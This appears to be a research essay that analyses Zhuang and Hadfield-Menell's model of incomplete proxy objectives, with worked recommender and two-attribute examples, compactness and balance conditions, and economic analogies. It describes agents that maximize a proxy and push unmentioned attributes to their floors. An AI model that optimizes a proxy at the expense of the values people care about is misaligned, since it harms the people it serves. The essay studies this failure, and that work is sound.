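Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot proxy and true utility as the system optimizes. The two diverge, with true utility rising at first, levelling off, and then falling quickly. A second plot covers every pair of attributes that could have served as the proxy, and in every case the person ends up with less utility than at the start. According to the caption, this happens because the example meets the conditions of Theorem 2.

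The curve's shape is easy to reproduce by hand. Suppose that no attribute can go below zero, that ad revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and that diversity and well-being start at 7 each, so the squares add up to 100. Suppose also that the agent raises the first two together and lowers the other two together, using the full budget throughout.

| Ad revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
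|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

For the first half of the optimization, raising the incomplete proxy also raises true utility, up to the best possible state, with 5 of everything. After that, true utility falls. The last step raises the proxy by 1 percent and lowers true utility by 1.86 units, about as much as the net loss over the whole optimization. The drop is steep at the end because the budget depends on squared amounts, so the last bit of diversity uses almost no budget and giving it up frees almost nothing for the other goods.

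But true utility stops falling at 14.14. The drop from the best state to this proxy's worst outcome is less than 6 units out of 20, about 29 percent, which is far from arbitrarily bad. If the platform had started at (1, 1, 5, 5), with plenty of unused attention, true utility would have risen from 12 to 14.14. Even a platform that already uses the whole budget can gain if it starts out lopsided enough. For example, one with 10 units of well-being and nothing else has a utility of 10, which the agent also raises.

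### Does the example meet the theorem's conditions?

This example meets the compactness condition. States whose squared coordinates sum to at most 100 lie within distance 10 of the origin, so for any u, those with utility at least u form a closed and bounded set.

The theorem assumes that the constraint function rises with every attribute, but a square rises only above zero. Below zero it falls as the attribute increases, so lowering diversity from 0 to −1 would use a unit of resources instead of freeing one. The proof relied on the agent always being able to gain by lowering an unmentioned attribute further, and here the agent can't gain by lowering it below zero.

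The theorems don't cover this constraint once attributes can be negative, and their conclusions can fail. Suppose we set all the floors at −1,000. The agent still leaves diversity and well-being at zero, because going lower would use up some of the budget for ad revenue. The unmentioned attributes therefore stay above their floors, contrary to the conclusion of Theorem 1. True utility also stays at 14.14 however low we set the floors, so no threshold B exists for u = 14, contrary to the conclusion of Theorem 2. Even an agent trying to hurt the person could not get true utility below −20, with all four attributes at −5.

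If we keep the floors at zero instead, the squares rise over the whole range of possible states. The exchange argument then works, and diversity and well-being end at their floors, but those floors aren't low enough to produce more than the moderate loss above. Either way, we don't need Theorem 2 to explain the plotted decline. With floors at zero, every pair of attributes leads to a final utility of 14.14, which is a loss if the platform starts above that.

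Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell probably didn't intend a floor of zero, since they later describe a worst case in which the recommender reduces content diversity "arbitrarily", which the sum-of-squares constraint doesn't allow. Peer review may have shaped the example. The paper's first NeurIPS reviewer asked for linear utility functions, a convex set of possible states, and pictures of things such as infinite paths towards negative utility, and raised the score after Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell promised a linear U and a convex C. A plain sum for utility and a sum of squares for the constraint fit that request, except that a ball of radius 10 contains no infinite paths. The two-attribute example would have served better, because it also has a linear utility and a convex constraint, and its powers of two increase with the exponent even at negative values.

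### Extending the costs below zero

The recommender example can be repaired by choosing how much of the resources an attribute uses when it is negative. We keep the square above zero, but below zero we need a continuous function that keeps falling as the attribute falls, so that lowering the attribute always frees resources. Many functions do this, with very different results.

The simplest choice is a straight line of slope 1, so each unit that diversity or well-being drops below zero frees one unit of resources. If both have floors of −10, the agent frees 20 units and has 120 to spend on ad revenue and engagement quality, the two attributes in its proxy. Each rises to √60, or 7.75, and true utility ends at 15.5 − 20 = −4.5. With floors of −100, the budget grows to 300, the proxy attributes reach 12.2 each, and true utility ends at −175.5. True utility ends below zero once both floors are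 below about −7.6, and it falls without limit as the floors are lowered. The losses grow in proportion to the floors, but the resources needed grow with the square of each proxy attribute, so quadrupling the budget only doubles those attributes.

Suppose instead that an attribute below zero frees units equal to its square, so that diversity at −10 frees 100 units and at −100 frees 10,000. This constraint also rises with every attribute. With both floors at −10, the agent has 300 units to use and true utility ends at 4.5. With floors at −100 it ends at 0.5, and with floors at −1,000 at 0.05. As the floors fall, true utility approaches zero without reaching it, because the freed units now grow fast enough to offset nearly all the damage.

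A third possibility is that lowering an attribute below zero frees very little. If the cost below zero is 2^s − 1, where s is the attribute's value, each attribute can free at most one unit however far it falls. With floors of −100, the agent's proxy score is only 0.14 higher than with floors of zero, but true utility ends at −185.7, slightly worse than with the straight-line cost.

The number of attributes in the proxy also matters, and under negative squares it determines whether the person gains or loses. Below, the proxy is the sum of one, two or three of the four attributes. Every attribute left out of the proxy ends at −100, except in the first row, where it cannot go below zero.

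| What one unmentioned attribute frees below zero | Proxy counts one | Proxy counts two | Proxy counts three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (floor at 0) | 10 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Just under 1 unit | −289.9 | −185.7 | −82.6 |
| 100 units (straight line) | −280.0 | −175.5 | −75.5 |
| 10,000 units (negative square) | −126.5 | 0.5 | 74.1 |

In the second and third rows, adding attributes to the proxy reduces the loss but doesn't prevent it, and lower floors would make every entry worse without limit. Theorem 2 predicts this because the compactness condition holds for both rows. The condition fails for negative squares, where the agent with a three-attribute proxy sacrifices the fourth attribute and raises the person's utility far above the 20 units possible without negative values. Lower floors would raise it further. The agent with a one-attribute proxy still does severe harm in the same world.

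The depth of the loss therefore depends on how much an agent saves by letting an attribute fall very low, and on what it gains from those savings. A general test for unlimited loss uses the same comparison. The loss is worst in the table row where lowering the attribute saves almost nothing, because the agent still has a reason to lower it but gains very little to offset the harm. If lowering it saved nothing, the agent would have no reason to do so, and if it saved a great deal, the savings could make up for the harm.

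Which row best matches a real platform is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between attributes. A floor of zero may be about right for diversity, which plausibly can't fall any further once every user sees the same post over and over. Well-being, however, can go well below neutral. A platform saves money by cutting moderators, but once they are all gone, letting the community get more hostile saves no more wages, though it could bring in a little more ad revenue if angry people click more.

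## When can gains in one attribute never make up for losses in another?

Whether hostility on a platform does unlimited damage depends on how many resources the platform frees by tolerating it and what gains those resources produce. The compactness condition restricts such trade-offs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain it loosely as the idea that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

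Suppose someone keeps giving up one attribute and uses the freed resources to increase another. The early trades may do the person good, but the condition requires later ones to be bad enough that true utility falls without limit if the trading never stops. It isn't enough for the later trades to be slightly unfavourable, because a series of shrinking losses can add up to a finite total. The condition must hold for every pair of attributes, whichever of the two is given up.

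Two tendencies make it harder for gains in one attribute to make up for losses in another. One is diminishing marginal utility, since a tenth meal in a day is worth less to a person than the first. The other is rising opportunity cost, as in the two-attribute example, where each further unit of happiness uses up twice as much of the budget as the one before. Either tendency can prevent gains from ever making up for losses on its own, but only if it is strong enough.

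### Sensitivity and Proposition 1

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the two tendencies in a single quantity, the sensitivity of an attribute. It is the slope of U divided by the slope of C,

sensitivity of i = (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i),

or roughly how much true utility the person gains from one more unit of resources spent on attribute i. It falls as the attribute grows if extra units become less valuable or more expensive.

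In the two-attribute example, x has a sensitivity of 1/(2^x · ln 2). That is 1.44 when x is 0 and 0.09 when x is 4. Once the agent has pushed beauty down to −10, beauty's sensitivity is about 1,477 and happiness's is about 0.07. At those rates, moving one unit of the budget from beauty to happiness costs the person 1,477 units of utility and returns 0.07. (The agent can't actually move a whole unit, because beauty is by then using only a thousandth of one.)

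Proposition 1 gives three conditions that together guarantee compactness:

1. The sensitivity of each attribute never rises as that attribute grows, and it tends to zero.
2. U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute.
3. The slope of C in every attribute is always at least some fixed positive number η.

The requirement of separate terms excludes attributes that affect each other's worth, like left and right shoes. The requirement on the slope of C means that giving up a unit of an attribute frees at least η units of resources, however low the attribute already is.

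### A proof in units of resources

The proposition is easier to prove if we measure each attribute by the resources it uses. Write

U(s) = u_1(s_1) + … + u_L(s_L) and C(s) = c_1(s_1) + … + c_L(s_L) − R,

where R is the budget, and let r_i = c_i(s_i) be the spending on attribute i. Since c_i always climbs at a rate of at least η, spending runs over the whole number line as the attribute does, and each level of spending matches exactly one level of the attribute. Spending can be negative. This happens when an attribute has sunk so low that it frees resources for the others, as the recommender's well-being did under the straight-line cost.

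In these units the constraint is r_1 + … + r_L ≤ R, whose edge is a straight line when there are two attributes. True utility becomes v_1(r_1) + … + v_L(r_L), where v_i(r_i) is attribute i's contribution at allocation r_i. By the chain rule, the slope of v_i is u_i′/c_i′, the sensitivity of attribute i. This sensitivity never rises as r_i increases, so v_i is concave.

A sum of concave functions is concave, so the spending plans that are within budget and give the person at least u form a convex set, meaning that the straight segment between any two of them stays inside the set. Convexity makes compactness much easier to check. *Arbitrage and Equilibrium in Economies with Externalities* (Le Van, Page and Wooders, 2000) restates the standard result that a closed convex set is compact exactly when it contains no straight ray that goes on forever.

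So it is enough to check straight rays, which start at an acceptable plan and change the spending on each attribute at a constant rate forever. To stay within budget, the rates must add up to zero or less, so at least one attribute must shrink. Each growing attribute eventually adds almost nothing per unit of spending, because its sensitivity tends to zero. Each unit of spending cut from a shrinking attribute lowers utility by at least as much as it did at the start, because the attribute's sensitivity can't fall as it shrinks. Eventually utility is lost faster than it is gained, by at least a fixed margin, so true utility drops below u. Every ray therefore leaves the set, so the set is compact. It is also compact in the original units, because when the slope of C is at least η, a bounded range of spending allows only a bounded range of each attribute.

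Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof also follows straight rays, but it uses the attributes' original units, in which the acceptable states need not form a convex set. Checking rays isn't enough then, because a nonconvex set can be unbounded without containing a ray. The region between the curves y = x² and y = 2x² is an example. Proposition 1 is correct, and the change of units fills the gap in the proof.

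### The slope test

This proof works under a weaker assumption than Proposition 1 makes. Each unit of resources moved from the shrinking attributes to the growing ones only has to add less value than it removes. The marginal value of the growing attributes doesn't have to fall to zero.

Call the limit of an attribute's sensitivity as spending on it grows without limit its top slope, and the limit as spending sinks without limit its bottom slope. The bottom slope may be infinite. If U and C are sums of separate terms, spending can range over the whole line, and sensitivities never rise, then there is an exact test:

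compactness holds if and only if the top slope of each attribute is below the bottom slope of every other attribute.

Suppose the test fails because the top slope of i is at least the bottom slope of j. A concave function is never flatter than its top slope or steeper than its bottom slope, so for each unit of resources the agent moves from j to i, the person gains at least as much from i as they lose from j. The agent can therefore keep moving resources forever without making the person worse off, so the set of acceptable states is unbounded.

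If the test is passed, true utility falls without limit along any ray that stays within budget. Spending on the shrinking attributes falls by at least as much as spending on the growing ones rises. Far enough along the ray, each unit of spending removed lowers the person's true utility by more than any unit added raises it.

Proposition 1 passes the test because all the top slopes are zero and bottom slopes are always positive. Having all the bottom slopes infinite would also be enough. Economists have found the same two conditions in financial markets. *Arbitrage and asset market equilibrium in infinite dimensional economies with short-selling* (Ha-Huy, Le Van and Nguyen, 2016) studies traders whose wealth can be any number, positive or negative. If all the traders are risk-averse, the usual condition against endless profitable trading holds when everyone's marginal utility tends to zero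 as wealth grows without limit, or when everyone's tends to infinity as debt grows without limit. Risk-neutral traders have constant marginal utility, and if the market has several of them, they must also agree on the probabilities. Otherwise two of them could keep raising the stakes of a bet that both expect to win.

### Five small worlds

The test is easiest to understand with two attributes and a constraint that is already linear. Sensitivity is then the slope of utility. In each row below, the agent's proxy includes one attribute, and the other falls to its minimum of −10.

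| True utility | Constraint | Outcome if the proxy counts x | Outcome if the proxy counts y | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + 2y | x + y ≤ 5 | −5 | 20 | Fails |
| x + y | x + y ≤ 5 | 5 | 5 | Fails |
| Amounts below zero count double | x + y ≤ 0 | −10 | −10 | Holds |
| The same, with y worth three times as much | x + y ≤ 0 | −50 | 10 | Fails |
| −e^(−x) − e^(−y) | x + y ≤ 0 | −22,026 | −22,026 | Holds |

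The top row is Neth's straight-line example, in which lower floors help the person if the proxy counts y and ruin them if it counts x. The sensitivity is always 1 for x and 2 for y, so the top slope of y is above the bottom slope of x and the test fails. Utility rises with both attributes, and both draw on the same resources, so those two assumptions are not enough for the theorem.

With two attributes, each inequality in the test determines whether one proxy does unlimited damage. A proxy that counts only x does so exactly when the top slope of x is below the bottom slope of y. Theorem 2 covers every incomplete proxy, so it needs both inequalities.

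The condition can't hold when utility and the constraint are both linear. Each attribute's sensitivity is then constant, and each would have to be lower than the other, which is impossible. When the sensitivities are equal, as with x + y, the agent can lower y without limit and leave the person no worse off.

But the curve doesn't have to bend much. In the third row, a unit of either attribute is worth 1 above zero and 2 below it, and this single kink is enough for unlimited damage under both proxies. Sensitivity never approaches zero, so the condition in Proposition 1 is stronger than necessary. If y becomes three times as important, the result no longer holds for both proxies. The top slope of y is now 3 and the bottom slope of x is 2, so an agent that sacrifices x for y helps the person by one unit with each trade. For the condition to hold, the difference between gains and losses has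 to outweigh any difference in importance between the attributes.

The exponential utility in the last row meets all three conditions of Proposition 1. Its top slopes are zero and its bottom slopes are infinite. The person's best state is (0, 0), with a true utility of −2. With a floor of −1, an agent that counts only x lowers this to about −3.1, a loss of only about 1.1. With a floor of −10, the loss is about 22,000, and lowering the floor by one more unit multiplies it by about 2.7. In the two-attribute example, the loss at the same floor was only about 12. Both worlds satisfy the compactness condition, so we can infer from it that the loss has no limit, but very little about how large the loss is at a given floor.

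### When a sinking attribute frees almost nothing

The two-attribute example doesn't meet the conditions of Proposition 1. Its utility and constraint are sums of separate terms, and its sensitivities fall towards zero as the attributes grow, but the slope of 2^y also tends to zero as y decreases, so no fixed η > 0 lies below it. The slope test doesn't apply either, because spending on beauty is 2^y, which can't go below zero and so doesn't range over the whole real line. Compactness still holds, so the conditions of Proposition 1 are sufficient but not necessary.

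It holds here because lowering beauty frees at most the resources beauty was using, so happiness stays below 4.33 while the loss of beauty has no limit. The same reasoning works whenever U and C are sums of separate terms, the resources used on each attribute have a lower limit, and raising any attribute without limit would take unlimited resources. Under these conditions, no attribute can grow forever, and compactness holds exactly when each attribute's own contribution to utility falls without limit as the attribute decreases.

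Together, these two rules explain the results for the recommender with different costs below zero. When an attribute could free at most one unit, its gains had a ceiling and its losses didn't. Under the straight-line cost, the top slopes are 0 and the bottom slopes are 1, so the condition holds. Under negative squares, an attribute at −100 frees about 200 units of resources when it drops by one more unit, and the bottom slopes are 0 as well. The top slopes are no longer below them, and a proxy that counted three of the four attributes made the person better off. (The recommender's utility isn't quite concave in spending, because squares are flat near zero. A strict gap between the slopes at the far ends is still enough for compactness, but a tie has to be checked by hand.)

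### The same condition in markets

Economists care about this kind of compactness because it bears on whether an economy has an equilibrium. Le Van and colleagues study economies in which traders can sell unlimited amounts of things they don't own. If one trader wants to buy ever more of one good by selling another, and a second trader wants the reverse, they can keep swapping forever and no equilibrium exists. Le Van and colleagues prove that there is no such unbounded sequence of trades exactly when the set of allocations that leave each trader at least as well off as their starting endowment is compact, and that an equilibrium then exists.

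Compactness therefore helps in a market, because it means that mutually acceptable trading has to stop somewhere. In the 2020 model, the same property makes incomplete proxies ruinous. Traders can refuse an exchange that would hurt them, so they stop when no acceptable trades remain. An agent with an incomplete proxy continues past that point because its objective doesn't account for the person's loss.

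### Do people's values satisfy the condition?

Some judgments about value lend support to the condition. Neth argues that the university department in his example might reasonably accept slightly less significant papers in return for many more of them, but that no number of papers can make up for minimal significance. However, he uses this to defend two other assumptions in place of compactness. Under them, the department ends up worse off than it could have been, or than it was, which could be true even if the loss is moderate.

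The United Nations faced a similar question with its Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education into one number for each country. Until 2010 the index was an arithmetic mean, so a given fall in health could always be offset by the same gain elsewhere. It then became a geometric mean, which multiplies the components. Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that publishes the index, defended the change in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that a country that has just been through an HIV epidemic should put more emphasis on health than before, and that the old formula couldn't reflect this. *On Human Development Indicators* (Fleurbaey, 2018) also argues for some complementarity between the components, saying that balanced development matters for individuals and societies.

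The geometric mean has a close connection to the two-attribute example. Let X = 2^x and Y = 2^y be the amounts of two ordinary goods. The constraint then says that X + Y can be at most 20, and true utility is log₂(XY), which is twice the logarithm of the geometric mean of X and Y. So a person who shares out a fixed budget between two goods, and whose utility is the logarithm of their geometric mean, satisfies the compactness condition. (The geometric mean itself can't go below zero, so it matters that we take the logarithm.)

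The economists Bill Easterly and Laura Freschi, drawing on work by Martin Ravallion, criticized the change to the index because the exchange rates it implied between income and years of life differed between rich and poor countries by a factor of up to 17,000. Rodríguez replied that large gaps follow automatically once the components are imperfect substitutes, and that the index is not a utility function but a measure of people's capabilities, meaning their chances to pursue a life they value. His reply is fair, but the two-attribute example raises the same worry. With beauty at −10, a little extra spending on beauty is worth about 20,000 times as much to the person as the same spending on happiness, and this ratio roughly doubles with each further unit of beauty lost. If a factor of 17,000 seems absurd, there is reason to doubt that people's values resemble those in the example.

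Surveys about nature give evidence against the condition. *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2025) collects 735 pairs of average income and average willingness to pay for ecosystem services from 396 studies. It finds an income elasticity of about 0.6, so when income is 10 percent higher, people will pay about 6 percent more. In economists' standard model, the elasticity of substitution between nature and market goods is the inverse of this figure, about 1.7. Market goods can make up for having no nature at all only if that elasticity is above 1, the value that corresponds to the geometric mean. If the two count equally and a person starts with one unit of each, the model implies that they would be equally well off with 5.7 units of market goods and no nature. The estimates for particular services, from water purification to spiritual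 value, also imply elasticities of substitution above 1.

This evidence should be read cautiously because the surveys ask people what they would pay for particular services, and none of those people has lost all of nature. Applying the results to total loss assumes that the elasticity stays constant as nature declines to nothing, which is doubtful for anything people need a minimum of to survive. The compactness condition concerns that extreme, where there is the least evidence. Drupp and colleagues themselves emphasise that substitution is limited, and they calculate that the World Bank's estimates of the non-timber value of forests should be about 40 percent higher.

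Moral philosophy doesn't settle the matter either. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how good the future could be, suggests treating the value of the future as a product of many factors, so that one serious flaw can remove most of it. This resembles the compactness condition, but a product of positive factors shrinks towards zero rather than falling without limit. The essays also describe a future full of "happiness machines", blissful beings with no meaningful autonomy or growth. If wellbeing includes goods such as knowledge and friendship, this future may have lost almost everything of value. If only conscious experience matters, the bliss makes up for everything else and this future may be close to ideal.

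The number of happy lives is a harder case. On the total view in population ethics, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so the billionth happy life adds as much as the first. If each life also takes the same resources, the sensitivity of this attribute is constant. The condition then fails if the person also values another attribute, such as the beauty of buildings, whose bottom slope is no higher than that constant. An agent could keep sacrificing beauty for more lives forever, and the person would have no reason to object.

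The condition is much more plausible for some attributes than for others. Plausibly, no amount of entertainment makes up for ever worse hunger, but the slope test has to hold for every ordered pair of attributes, and that is harder to believe for everything a person values. With 100 attributes there are 9,900 inequalities, and a single minor attribute that other goods can replace is enough to break the condition. But the condition also fails in Neth's straight-line world, where the proxy x is still ruinous, so a failure for some pair is little reason to think any particular proxy is safe.

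Cross and colleagues avoid the question by assuming that the set of possible states is bounded. This assumption is more plausible for the physical world, but it also limits how bad any outcome can be. Neth mainly objects that the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a lower bound, even though an incomplete proxy might serve someone with such a utility function very badly.

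## Does the result survive if there is a limit to how bad things can get?

Neth proves that the compactness condition fails whenever true utility has a lower limit. If utility never falls below some level u, then every state within the budget gives the person at least u, so all of these states are acceptable at that level. Ignoring the floors, lowering an attribute only takes C further below zero and keeps the state within the budget, so the set of acceptable states is unbounded and therefore not compact.

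Theorem 2 characterizes unlimited loss, which is impossible if there is a limit to how bad things can get, so its condition has to exclude such limits. Neth objects that the condition is too strong, because incomplete proxies do much the same harm with or without a limit, and so a condition that excludes limits can't be the reason for the harm. He also thinks it is too weak, because it can hold while the agent leaves the person better off.

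### The same agent on a bounded scale

To put a limit on the two-attribute example, Neth applies the sigmoid function to the sum of the attributes:

U = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x + y))).

This maps the old utility into the range between 0 and 1 without changing how states rank. The agent still counts only x, so it pushes y to its floor as before. The best state is still the even split, with x and y both at 3.32, where U is 0.9987. With the floor at zero, the agent ends in the corner, where U is 0.986.

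That is a failure, but a small one, since the person loses only about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lower floors give a more convincing example. True utility ends at 0.34 if the floor of y is −5, and at 0.003, almost the lowest possible value, if the floor is −10.

Much of Theorem 2 still holds after the change of scale. The forward proof fixes a level u at the start and only needs the acceptable states at that level to be compact, so we can apply it to each level separately. For example, the sigmoid is at least 0.01 exactly when x + y is at least about −4.6. The states within budget that meet this condition form a compact set, as they did in the original example, so any floor below about −8.9 guarantees an outcome of 0.01 or worse. The same reasoning works for every level above zero.

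We can therefore require compactness only at levels above the lower limit of U. Then for any state, however bad, a low enough floor on any one unmentioned attribute ensures that the agent leaves the person no better off than in that state. The short repair of the converse still works, with a level just below u in place of u − 1. This version depends only on how the person ranks states, so it holds whether or not U is bounded below.

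But some limits violate even the weaker condition. Suppose happiness and beauty each have their own sigmoid, and true utility is the sum of the two. The best state gives the person 1.93. With a floor of −10, an agent that counts only happiness leaves them with 0.99, and lower floors make almost no difference, because beauty's sigmoid is already close to zero. A state with x = 4 gives the person at least 0.9 however low y goes, so the set of acceptable states at that level is unbounded.

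So if the limit applies only to the total, ruining one attribute can still bring the total close to its minimum, as it can with a product of positive factors. But if each attribute's contribution has its own limit, the person loses only the share the ruined attribute provided, about half in this example.

### Is there a limit?

Some decision theorists think utility must be bounded because unbounded utility causes problems with gambles. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) imagine Lin, who values every extra dollar equally and owns a ticket for the St. Petersburg gamble. Someone will toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and the ticket pays $2 if this takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds one dollar to the expected payout, so the ticket is worth more to Lin than any sum it could pay.

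A stranger offers Lin a second, independent ticket plus $100 in exchange for hers, and she spends $50 travelling to make the swap. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than $116, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had paid. She follows her preferences at each step and ends up worse off than if she had stayed at home.

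Russell and Isaacs trace the problem to a principle that Lin's preferences violate. Under this principle, if one option is at least as good as another in every case, even when there are infinitely many cases, it is at least as good overall. They show that anyone who accepts this principle and the standard axioms can't accept that there is an endless series of outcomes, each at least twice as good as the one before, or each at least twice as bad. But any utility function that meets the compactness condition allows a series that keeps getting twice as bad, because the function falls continuously and without limit.

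There are also strong arguments against a limit. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, gives one using an example about happy lives, which we can adapt to a lower limit by using miserable lives instead. Suppose that n miserable lives already bring the world very close to the lowest possible utility. Now compare two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads gives one happy person an extra chocolate bar, and tails results in 100n miserable lives. In the second, heads gives no chocolate bar, and tails results in only n miserable lives. The other 99n miserable lives barely lower a utility that is already near its limit, so the first gamble has the higher expected utility. Goodsell calls the corresponding judgement about happy lives ridiculous.

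Russell and Isaacs also take such cases seriously, but are "not sure what to think". They show that there is another way to avoid Lin's troubles besides a limit. Utilities could be lists of bounded numbers, compared by their first entries, then by their second entries to break ties, and so on. The 2020 model can't use this solution, because its U is a single real number.

These arguments bear on Theorem 2 only indirectly, because they are about gambles and the 2020 model has none. In any one problem, the floors also put a lower limit on the utility of the possible states, so the person can't face a gamble over ever worse outcomes. Such a gamble would arise only for someone who didn't know where the floors were and thought they might be arbitrarily low. Still, decision theorists haven't settled whether utility has a lower limit, and it would be awkward if the case against incomplete proxies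 depended on the answer.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth's other objection is that the compactness condition is too weak. He bases this on the person who starts at (2, 2). The condition holds, but the agent leaves this person slightly better off because the floor isn't low enough for the agent to do harm.

Neth proposes two replacements, both of which concern only states that are possible once we take the floors into account. The first is Minimal Balance:

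in every possible state with the highest true utility, some unmentioned attribute is above its floor.

Theorem 1 then implies that the agent can't give the person the best possible outcome. Its path can settle only at a state where every unmentioned attribute is at its floor, and none of the best states is like that.

Neither Minimal Balance nor compactness implies the other. In the two-attribute example, where the best state is an even split, Minimal Balance holds, and it still holds after we apply the sigmoid and compactness fails. In the earlier world with the constraint 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20, where the best state for the person has x at its floor, compactness holds but Minimal Balance fails.

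Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing the attributes to people who must divide a fixed amount of resources. True utility is like the best settlement for everyone, and a proxy is like a deal that some of them make without the others. It would be surprising if the best settlement gave nothing to the people left out of that deal.

But falling short of the best need not be a disaster. Minimal Balance holds for the person who starts at (2, 2), and the agent still improves that person's life. Neth therefore adds a stronger condition, Actual Balance:

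some unmentioned attribute is above its floor now, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present state.

Under Actual Balance, the starting state is better than any state with that attribute at its floor. Theorem 1 then implies real harm, because the final state has that attribute at its floor. Actual Balance also entails Minimal Balance, because every best state is at least as good as the starting state and so must have the attribute above its floor.

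In the two-attribute example, the best state with y at zero is the corner, where true utility is 4.25. Actual Balance holds for a person at (3, 3), whose utility of 6 is higher than that, but fails for a person at (2, 2), whose utility is only 4.

| Condition | What it implies about the outcome | Start (3, 3) | Start (2, 2) | What it needs from true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness condition | As bad as one likes, if the floor is low enough | Holds | Holds | A numerical scale |
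| Minimal Balance | Not the best possible | Holds | Holds | A set of best states |
| Actual Balance | Worse than the start | Holds | Fails | A ranking of states |

The last column matters to anyone who doubts that we can put numbers on how good the world is. The compactness condition still holds after a change of unit or zero point, like the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it may not hold after a change that preserves only the order of states, such as the sigmoid. Actual Balance still holds after any change that preserves the order, and Neth points out that some pairs of states may even be impossible to compare. Minimal Balance requires still less, since it depends only on which states are best. Neth takes this as a reason to prefer his two conditions to compactness, but their advantage is smaller than it looks, because the weaker, level-by-level version of the compactness condition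 also depends only on the order.

### Does Actual Balance explain the harm or assume it?

Actual Balance makes it very easy to prove that the agent does harm, so it may assume what it should explain. In the two-attribute example, it does. The agent ends up in the best state with y at its floor. Testing the condition means checking whether the start is better than that state, which is the same as checking whether the agent does harm.

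With more attributes, Actual Balance is stricter than necessary, because it can fail even when the agent does harm. In the content recommender example with floors at zero, the agent lowers true utility from 16 to 14.14. But if only diversity were at zero, the other three attributes could each be at 5.77, for a total of 17.3, which is higher than the initial 16. The same would be true if only well-being were at zero, so Actual Balance fails.

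The agent never reaches those better states, because it drives both unmentioned attributes to zero. It is therefore enough that every possible state with all the unmentioned attributes at their floors is worse than the present one. Neth sometimes describes his idea this way. This weaker condition holds in the recommender example, because the best such state has a utility of only 14.14.

If the possible states form a compact set, as Neth assumes, the weaker condition holds exactly when every proxy based on the chosen attributes leaves the person worse off. By Theorem 1, every such proxy does so if the condition holds. For the converse, suppose the condition fails. Then some state with all the unmentioned attributes at their floors is at least as good as the present. The person could use true utility as the proxy, with the unmentioned attributes fixed at their floors. This proxy is continuous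 and strictly increasing in the attributes it covers, and an agent that maximizes it ends in the best state of this kind, which is no worse than the present.

So the weaker condition is equivalent to the harm it is supposed to explain, and Actual Balance is stronger still. The best reply is that the equivalence is no more obvious than Theorem 1. Neth's university department, for example, maximizes the number of papers it publishes. Theorem 1 turns the question of whether this will end badly into a question about values, namely whether the department would be worse off than today if its papers were as insignificant as papers can be, however many it published. Without the theorem, the answer might seem to depend on the department's behaviour, such as how clever its members are or in what order they make changes.

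People can often answer questions like this without a measure of the neglected attribute or a formula for true utility. We don't need a scale for health to know that no number of steps per day would make up for the worst possible health. The compactness condition is harder to check because it requires us to judge trade-offs at imaginary levels below the floors.

The question is harder when the agent could bring very large gains. Neth appeals to Chesterton's Fence, the idea that there is usually some reason for the way things are and we should understand it before changing them. This is good advice, but it doesn't show that the present is better than every state with some attribute at its floor, and that claim becomes harder to believe as resources grow. If we raise the budget in the two-attribute example from 20 to 100 and keep the floor at zero, an agent that counts only x raises x to 6.63.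 A person who starts at (3, 3) then gains 0.63 in utility even though beauty falls to zero. Actual Balance holds for this person only if the budget is below 65. But the best possible utility has also risen, to 11.29, so optimizing the proxy now leaves the person 4.66 short of the best, almost twice as much as before.

### How much is it worth paying to measure true utility?

The two balance conditions correspond to the two kinds of loss from the worked examples. Minimal Balance ensures that the ideal proxy loss, measured from the best possible state, is positive. Actual Balance ensures the same for the actual proxy loss, measured from the starting state. (If several states tie for the best proxy score, Neth suggests using the worst of them.)

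Under Neth's rule, maximizing true utility with a penalty of c is better than optimizing the proxy if c is less than the ideal proxy loss. The rule omits the option of doing neither.

| Start (floor of y at zero) | Do nothing | Optimize the proxy | Pay c and maximize true utility | Paying is best if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 6.64 − c | 0.64 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | 6.64 − c | 2.40 |

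The person who starts at (3, 3) has an ideal proxy loss of 2.40, but should give up much less than that to reach the best state. Giving up 2 would leave them with 4.64, which is better than the proxy's 4.25 but much worse than the 6 they already have. In general, the most it is worth giving up is the smaller of the ideal proxy loss and the gain from the present state to the best one.

This matters most when the floor is very low. With a floor of −100, the ideal proxy loss is about 102, but measuring true utility is still worth at most 0.64 to a person at (3, 3) who can leave the agent switched off. The size of the possible disaster is a reason not to optimize the proxy, but it doesn't make the measurement more valuable to someone who can keep the agent off.

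Both calculations subtract one utility from another, so they require a numerical scale. With only a ranking, we can tell that a proxy does harm, but not how much it is worth giving up to avoid that harm.

### How soon does the harm come?

None of these results specifies how long the process takes, because the model doesn't fix the agent's speed. Neth acknowledges this limitation, citing Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, and notes that any result about speed would need further assumptions about the path.

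The theorem does not determine how soon a person becomes worse off. Suppose a person starts at (3, 3), and the agent first spends the unused resources on x, then keeps halving y and puts everything it frees into x. True utility drops below its starting value of 6 once y falls below 2. If y halves every day, that takes about 14 hours. If it halves every century, it takes about 58 years, and the person may not live to see the loss. The theorem and both balance conditions apply equally to the fast and slow agents.

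True utility may also fall from the start, since the agent can take its steps in any order. Stopping once things get worse, as Neth advises, therefore doesn't guarantee that the person gains anything, and it requires someone to notice the decline in time.

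## Do unmentioned attributes really fall when the measured ones rise?

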